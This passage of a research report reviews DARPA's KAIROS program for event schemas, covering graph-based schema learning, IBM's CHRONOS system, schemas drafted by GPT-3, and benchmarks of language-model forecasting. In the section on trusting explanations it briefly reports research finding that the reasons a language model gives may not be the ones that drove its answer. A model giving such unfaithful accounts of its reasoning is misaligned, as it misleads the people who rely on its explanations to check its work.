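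Chen and colleagues write that the DARPA program manager set the framework for defining these steps "at its outset", including a check that each step appears in documents. They do not name the manager, but Onyshkevych held the post when the program launched. If Onyshkevych did set this rule, it is some evidence of an approach that required a schema to describe what documents report, not only what an expert thinks usually happens.

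### How one program learned a schema for bombings

*The Future is not One-dimensional* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the Illinois group, describes one of the early methods in detail. Earlier programs had mostly learned chains in which one event follows another. A car bombing does not fit a chain, because the attacker must obtain both explosives and a vehicle before assembling the bomb, and afterwards the blast, the crash or the vehicle itself may hurt people. Li and colleagues therefore represented a complex event as a graph, a network of points joined by links.

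Their main test used 6,399 documents about attacks, most of them with improvised explosive devices. They began with Wikipedia articles and followed the links to news reports, treating all documents linked to one article as describing the same complex event. Extraction software found the events, participants and relations in each group, merged repeated mentions, and estimated the order of events. The team then replaced names with types, so that a particular suspect became a PERSON. This produced 430 graphs, one per complex event, and the team used 343 of them for training.

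A neural network learned to rebuild these graphs one event at a time. If G₀ is the starting graph and Gᵢ is the graph after i events, the probability of a complete graph G is

p(G) = p(G₁ | G₀) × p(G₂ | G₁) × … × p(Gₙ | Gₙ₋₁).

Training adjusted the network to make the real graphs as probable as possible. Suppose that the graph so far contains an ATTACK. The network adds the next event as follows:

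1. It averages its numerical descriptions of the events so far and computes a probability for every type of event that could come next. ARREST might be one of the more probable types.
2. It gives the new event the roles that the ontology lists for an arrest: DETAINEE, JAILOR and PLACE.
3. It updates the description of every event and participant using those of its neighbours in the graph.
4. For each role, it computes whether the participant is new or already in the graph. The DETAINEE is probably the same person as the ATTACKER, while the JAILOR is probably someone new.
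5. It adds relations between participants, for example that the place of the arrest is part of the place of the attack.
6. It links the arrest to the earlier events that it follows.

The process ends when the network produces an end marker. To obtain a schema, the team ran the trained network from an empty graph and took the most probable option at each step. The network could also start from a partial graph and predict what would come next.

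Li and colleagues compared the method with two older ones. An event language model learns which event is likely to follow a sequence of others, and pattern mining finds sequences that occur often. Human annotators wrote one schema for each of the four types of attack as an answer key for the learned schemas. The first four rows below give F-scores against this key, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row gives the share of cases in which the top guess matched one of the events that ended a test graph.

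| | Graph model | Event language model | Pattern mining | Human schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 59.7 | 49.2 | 47.9 | – |
| Sequences of two events | 21.5 | 17.8 | 18.4 | – |
| Sequences of three events | 7.8 | 5.3 | 4.8 | – |
| Links through participants | 10.7 | – | 5.4 | – |
| Final event guessed correctly | 74.1% | 51.3% | 37.8% | 22.2% |

The graph model did best in every comparison, but it was much better at listing the right events than at ordering or connecting them. Its F-score for sequences of three events was 7.8, so the learned schemas shared few such sequences with the human ones. Extraction caused much of the trouble. Li and colleagues attribute 43% of the schema errors caused by extraction to events in the wrong order and 34% to missing events.

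The prediction test was hard on the human schemas, so it doesn't clearly show that learned schemas are better. The team flattened each human schema into a sequence and looked for the longest overlap with the events so far, so a small variation could spoil the match. In one case, the human schema predicted a trial because it matched an attack followed by a death, although the graph contained no arrest. The network used the whole graph and avoided this mistake. It also predicted events directly, without using the schema that the team had obtained from it. The 74.1% is therefore the network's score and doesn't measure how useful the finished schema would be to someone reading it.

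Information about participants and their relations barely helped with these predictions. Without it, the network still predicted a final event correctly 73.4% of the time, although its score for listing events fell from 59.7 to 55.0.

The method also depended on having many past cases. On a broader collection with 82 types of complex event, its lead over the event language model in listing events shrank from about 11 points to about 3. That collection had 451 training graphs, or five or six per type, compared with about 86 per type for the attacks. This is a problem for national security work, where the most important events may have few precedents. The method also still relied on annotation, because the extraction software had learned from labelled examples.

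### What people still did

*Human-in-the-Loop Schema Induction* (2023) reports that most KAIROS approaches learned schemas fully automatically from large collections of news. It argues against writing schemas purely by hand because people view the same concept differently, which makes their schemas inconsistent. ISI and Johns Hopkins combined automatic and manual methods.

At Johns Hopkins, software searched news for groups of events that often occurred together and assembled them into "skeleton" schemas, which had events but no participants. Undergraduates worked out what situation each skeleton described, named it, and added the participants and their relations. They produced 150 schemas this way, and another 82 from the Linguistic Data Consortium's written descriptions. Van Durme and White put the average time at about 30 minutes per schema, or about 116 hours for all 232. That is far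 less than the "prohibitively expensive" effort that Onyshkevych and five co-authors had expected scripts to take when they wrote in 1997. But these schemas were small, with a median of four events in the first group and six in the second, and the students did not have to invent the ontology.

### Could a language model do without schemas?

News stories are full of attacks followed by arrests, so a language model trained on enough of them might learn the pattern without anyone building a schema. Van Durme and White's own work supported this objection, since language models "did quite well" at filling in a missing event. In KAIROS, their team also found that large pre-trained models already contained a good deal of human background knowledge.

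They answered that the most likely next event is often not worth knowing. Asked what happens after an arrest, a language model predicts that the arrested person will say something, which is true but useless to an analyst. An older statistic, which favours pairs of events that occur together more often than by chance, has the opposite fault, because it finds meaningful connections that may be very rare. The team instead estimated how far one event causes another. Human judges found the resulting schemas more plausible than those from language models, and the method predicted events better than the older statistic did. This is a good argument against using raw likelihood to choose what goes into a schema, but it does not show that language models lack the necessary knowledge, since a different question might elicit it.

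Traceability is a better reason for explicit schemas. An analyst who warns of an attack has to show colleagues the evidence for the warning, and a probability alone gives them nothing to check. Highnam similarly told the senators that explanations help users judge how much to trust AI systems in general. KAIROS's tests required some traceability. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Assessment Data Included in this Release*, assessors judged a system's account of a complex event only if it included enough provenance (pointers to the source material) to justify the participants it named.

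Provenance lets analysts check past events against source documents. A predicted event has no source document, so they can check only the pattern behind the prediction. A written schema makes that pattern visible, but human-written schemas were the worst predictors in the test by Li and colleagues. The best predictor was a neural network whose forecasts each depended on the whole graph, and the schema decoded from it does not show how it reached any particular forecast.

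## How KAIROS systems performed and how language models changed them

Onyshkevych had probably left DARPA by March 2021, and most of the published KAIROS results are later than that. It is unclear whether he oversaw the first phase of testing, which took place no earlier than 2020, the date of one of its cases. The second phase almost certainly had a different manager, since the web pages used in its practice tests mostly carry copyright dates of 2021.

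It is unclear who that was. DARPA's program page marks KAIROS as complete and names no manager. According to DARPA's *Dr. William Corvey*, Corvey, a computational linguist from the Department of Defense, joined Onyshkevych's office in June 2020 to run programs in language technology and AI. Corvey's page does not mention KAIROS, so only the date and the subject of his programs suggest a connection.

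### Bombings, shootings and disease outbreaks

*KAIROS Phase 1 Evaluation Source Data, Annotation, and Assessment* (Chen, Tracey and colleagues, 2026), released on June 15, 2026, contains the data from the first evaluation, which covered 11 complex events. Nine were bombings, including the Manchester Arena attack of 2017 and the car bombing of a police academy in Bogotá in 2019. At least three of the nine were plots or failed attempts, so a schema that required an explosion would not have fitted them. The other two, which surprised the teams, were mass shootings in Orlando and El Paso.

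For each event, a system received 10 to 15 documents in English and Spanish, with text, images and video. Some were distractors, documents on other subjects that the system had to ignore.

Annotators recorded what happened in each case in a reference graph called Graph G, which listed the events in order, with their participants and the relations between them. Evaluators used it as the answer key for systems that worked from the documents. In a separate task, they gave teams the graph and asked them only to fit a schema to it, so extraction errors could not affect the result.

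Phase 2A moved to disease outbreaks. *KAIROS Phase 2 Quizlet* (Chen, Bies and colleagues, 2025) contains its practice tests, whose cases include salmonella in peanut butter in 2008 and botulism from nacho cheese sauce in 2017. This phase tested prediction by withholding some of the documents. Evaluators gave the teams a reference graph without the events that appeared only in withheld documents, and NIST scored the systems against the full graph. For example, if the visible articles report that diners fell ill and inspectors tested the food, and only a withheld article reports that the restaurant closed, a system with a good outbreak schema should predict the closure. Before one practice round, the organisers dropped two "overly rich" documents about the peanut butter case, presumably because those documents left too little to predict.

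Withholding documents lets evaluators check a prediction against what happened. The method is less reliable for software built on language models. These outbreaks were years old and widely reported, so the web text used to train a model could have included their outcomes, and the model could have reproduced them instead of predicting them.

The tests also required a lot of hand annotation, which KAIROS hoped to avoid in training. For the four outbreaks in the last practice round, annotators marked 577 events, along with 2,374 participants and other details, in 54 documents.

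### No public program-wide scores

In Phase 1, assessors at the Linguistic Data Consortium judged part of the output by hand. They first decided whether a system's account described the right complex event. If it did, they compared its events, and then each event's participants, with the reference graph. When a system reported a relevant event that the graph lacked, they looked for it in the documents. Their instructions were to be "lenient but principled". They reviewed only the first two completed schemas per case from each combination of systems that NIST selected, and began with the events to which the system assigned the highest confidence. Their judgments therefore reflect the systems' better output more than their typical output.

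Neither NIST nor DARPA appears to have published program-wide scores. NIST released its scoring programs as *KAIROS Evaluation Software* (2021), and the 2026 data release includes the assessors' individual judgments with the teams' names removed. Outside researchers could now calculate some Phase 1 results but could not tell which team produced them.

The remaining evidence comes from the teams' own reports. Van Durme and White measured how much of the news the Johns Hopkins schemas covered. For each document, they calculated the share of its events whose type appeared in a given schema. A document with two infections and a vaccination scores 2/3 against a schema that contains infection and death. Among documents with at least ten events, about 20–25% reached a score of 0.9 with the first 82 schemas, and 27–31% did with the full library of 232. Results were similar in English, Russian and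 Chinese. However, the measure does not account for the order of events or the people in them, and it counts repeated mentions. A document with nine attacks and one speech would reach 0.9 with any schema that contains an attack. The figures show that the library included many common types of event, but not that its schemas described the stories correctly.

### IBM's CHRONOS and the oil spill

IBM's team published a fuller test of a complete system in 2024. Chang, Fokoue and colleagues, in *CHRONOS*, ran their software on 34 complex events from the KAIROS evaluations, with 430 documents in total. It works in four steps:

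1. **Extract events.** The software translates Spanish and Russian text into English, finds the events and participants, and labels them with concepts from Wikidata, a public database. The team had found the usual fixed lists of event types too small.
2. **Choose a schema.** A neural network trained to judge whether one sentence implies another compares every sentence with the name of every schema, such as "hazardous spill". The schema with the highest average score wins.
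3. **Match events to the schema.** The same network pairs extracted events with steps in the schema. Matches that contradict the observed order lose points, and more telling events count for more. A detonation, for example, is much better evidence of a bombing than an injury is.
4. **Predict the unmatched steps.** A schema groups its steps under larger events. Each group has a rule that all of its steps happen, that at least one does, or that exactly one does. If the documents match part of an "all" group, the software predicts the rest.

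CHRONOS chose the right schema for 32 of the 34 stories. It misclassified the other two, both mass shootings, as bombings, and ranked the mass shooting schema second each time. CHRONOS matched 35% to 57% of the extracted events to the chosen schema, depending on the domain. Chang and colleagues did not want it to match every event, because a schema detailed enough to match everything in one story would make implausible predictions about others.

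Two annotators then judged the predictions for each story. A prediction counted as plausible if either thought it followed naturally from the story.

| Domain | Stories | Predicted events per story | Plausible events | Plausible participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 3 | 6.3 | 100% | 25% |
| Food-borne outbreak | 4 | 9.5 | 100% | 46% |
| Other disease outbreak | 6 | 8.0 | 100% | 68% |
| Hazardous spill | 3 | 6.3 | 100% | 88% |
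| Riot | 3 | 6.0 | 100% | 67% |
| Bombing | 10 | 10.8 | 100% | 59% |
| Other terrorist attack | 5 | 13.0 | 78% | 46% |

The software was much worse at predicting who or what would be involved. In one story about a coup, it reasonably predicted that somebody had planned something, but gave "country" as the thing planned. The participant figures would have been worse if the team had not first filtered out predictions with low confidence or the wrong type.

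The perfect scores for events are less impressive than they look. After processing articles about an oil spill off Mauritius, CHRONOS predicted that Mauritius and other countries would identify lessons learned from it. The annotators accepted this prediction, but most large accidents lead somebody to draw lessons. They did not check whether it happened, and the forecast would give an official no reason to do anything differently. A program that listed the steps of the spill schema without reading any articles might have done nearly as well on events, but the paper does not include such a baseline.

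Chang and colleagues concede part of this, writing that their predictions can amount to "commonsense inferences" and that they would like to measure other qualities, such as how actionable a prediction is. KAIROS's withheld documents offered a way to measure accuracy, but they report only plausibility.

### Schemas written by language models

IBM built its schema library by combining automatic extraction from Wikidata and Wikipedia, text from language models, and human editing. Other KAIROS teams relied more on language models.

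In *Zero-Shot On-the-Fly Event Schema Induction*, Dror, Wang and Roth (2022) built a schema for a kind of event from its name alone, without collecting documents on the subject. They had GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, write 30 news stories, 30 how-to articles and one list of steps about it. Their software kept the 30 articles closest to the topic, extracted the events, and assembled the recurring ones into a schema.

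These schemas predicted the final event correctly in 63.1% of cases, compared with 52.0% for the Illinois group's 2021 graph model, which had learned from real news. The two scores are only loosely comparable. The 63.1% counts synonyms as correct, and exact matching lowers it to 35.7%. But the graph model had the easier task of picking from a fixed list of event types rather than finding the right verb.

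The generated schemas included only 38% of the events in human-written ones, even when synonyms counted, compared with 55% for the graph model. Much of the loss seems to have come from the extraction software. When one of the researchers extracted events by hand from articles written by a newer version of GPT-3, coverage averaged 68% over ten topics. The paper's abstract also says the generated schemas were more complete than human ones "in the majority of examined scenarios", which overstates the results of a separate comparison. Testers preferred the generated schemas in 4 of 11 scenarios and the human schemas in 3, with ties in the other 4.

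One way to avoid any information loss from extraction was to have the model generate the steps directly. The system in *Human-in-the-Loop Schema Induction* did this with GPT-3 and let a person correct the result at each stage. In a trial on five scenarios, such as ordering food and corporate mergers, evaluators kept 50 of the 52 steps that GPT-3 generated. They reported spending 10 to 15 minutes on each schema, compared with about 30 for the Johns Hopkins students, although the two groups built different schemas. GPT-3 was less reliable at linking the steps. The evaluators added or deleted 34 links, 16 of them in the merger schema.

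Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) addressed this weakness in *Open-Domain Hierarchical Event Schema Induction by Incremental Prompting and Verification* by breaking the task into small questions. Their software prompts GPT-3 for the main events, then for what happens before, during and after each one. Finally, it prompts for comparisons between pairs of events: which starts first, which ends first and which lasts longer. If a clash starts after a protest begins, ends before the protest does and is shorter, the software records the clash as part of the protest.

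Li, Zhao and colleagues compared this with asking GPT-3 for the whole schema at once. The table gives F-scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Whole schema at once | Small questions |
|---|---|---|
| 18 new scenarios: events | 47.4 | 53.3 |
| 18 new scenarios: order of events | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| 18 new scenarios: events that are part of others | 17.5 | 48.5 |
| 11 older scenarios: events | 41.8 | 41.7 |
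| 11 older scenarios: order of events | 11.2 | 13.5 |
| 11 older scenarios: events that are part of others | 12.0 | 38.9 |

The method was far better at recognising that one event is part of another, but only modestly better at putting events in order. The older scenarios are the fairer test, because annotators made the answer key for the 18 new ones by correcting the method's own output. The gain in speed is less debatable, since the software produced a schema in under an hour, while methods that learn from collected news needed months of preparation for each new subject.

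In their 2024 final report on LESTAT, Freedman and colleagues describe a schema library that people and software built together at ISI. Each schema lists its steps in ordinary language, with links to Wikidata.

DARPA started KAIROS because hand-written schemas did not scale and supervised learning needed too many labelled examples. By 2023, a statistical model trained mostly on unlabelled text could draft a schema in minutes. This was in a sense the learning from "big data" that DARPA had asked for, but the model did most of its learning before anyone chose a subject for a schema.

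Schemas became easy to produce, which strengthened the objection that a language model might forecast events without them. Rare events remained a problem. Dror and colleagues doubted their method would be much use for planning an archaeological dig in unexplored territory, because the model's training text would contain little about it.

### Forecasting with and without explicit structure

In *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether explicit structure improves a language model's forecasts. Their software has the model play four experts, who focus respectively on time order, shared participants, preconditions and common sense. The experts debate for up to three rounds which events in a text caused which others, and the model then acts as judge and chooses what goes in the final causal graph. To forecast whether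 an event will happen, the model tries to add it to the graph, and predicts yes if the event fits at the end of a causal chain.

| Method | Forecasts correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | 51.3% |
| GPT-4, asked for a causal chain | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 with the causal graph | 62.7% |
| BERT (large version), trained on the same kind of question | 67.4% |
| Humans | 74.6% |

The graph raised GPT-4's accuracy by 11 points, but this supports KAIROS only indirectly, because the software builds a new graph for each text, while a KAIROS schema is a general pattern stored in advance. Some of the gain may also come from the debate, which gives the model much more opportunity to reason than a direct question does. Newer models often reason at length even when asked a question directly. BERT, an older and far smaller model, did better than the graph method without using a graph.

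Other recent forecasting research does not use schemas. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) explores training language models to forecast through reinforcement learning, since worked examples of good forecasting are hard to obtain. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. Each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual bet. Every match took place after the models' training data ended, so they could not have learned the results in training, whereas they could have learned the outcomes of the old outbreaks used in KAIROS. Football matches have only a few possible outcomes, though, and forecasting them is a poor guide to forecasting coups or epidemics.

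Broader tests ask about many kinds of real events. *Foresight Arena* (2026) summarises how leading models of 2024 did on one of them, ForecastBench. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The models scored about 0.136 unaided and 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts on some questions. The general public scored 0.121, and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, scored 0.096. Today's models are much more capable than those of 2024.

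None of these studies compared a current model's performance with and without a schema library. Schemas might still help, particularly with long or confusing sets of documents, but language models now forecast well enough without them that supporters of schemas would have to demonstrate the benefit.

### Can an analyst trust the explanation?

Chang and colleagues make a different argument for schemas, based on explanation. They cite 2023 research showing that the reasons a language model gives for an answer may not be the ones that influenced it. CHRONOS uses written rules to predict the remaining steps from the steps that matched, and it gives those same matches as its justification. Chang and colleagues therefore say that the justification's faithfulness "is guaranteed".

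The guarantee covers only the move from the schema to the prediction. A neural network chose the schema and made the matches, and its scores are no easier to inspect than those of other neural networks. A faithful justification can also be weak. For the "lessons learned" forecast, CHRONOS cited a sentence saying that France and Japan were helping Mauritius, which had activated its contingency plan for oil spills. That is good evidence of a response to the spill but hardly any that lessons would be learned. The forecast rests almost entirely on the schema's rule, and the paper includes no test of whether the rule is true.

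Koupaee and colleagues compared explanations based on their causal graphs with ones that GPT-4 wrote directly. The graph-based explanations won 41.6% of the comparisons on causality, lost 21.1% and tied the rest. GPT-4 did most of the judging, and the team checked its judgments against human ones. The study does not settle whether the explanations are faithful, because the ratings measure how good an explanation appears to a reader, and an explanation can rate well without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

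CHRONOS mistook two mass shootings for bombings, and these errors are a better argument for schemas than CHRONOS's guarantee is. Because it had chosen the wrong schema, it predicted events involving explosives. An analyst who saw "bombing" at the top of the justification could find the mistake at once, discard every prediction that depended on it, and switch to the mass shooting schema, which the software had ranked second.
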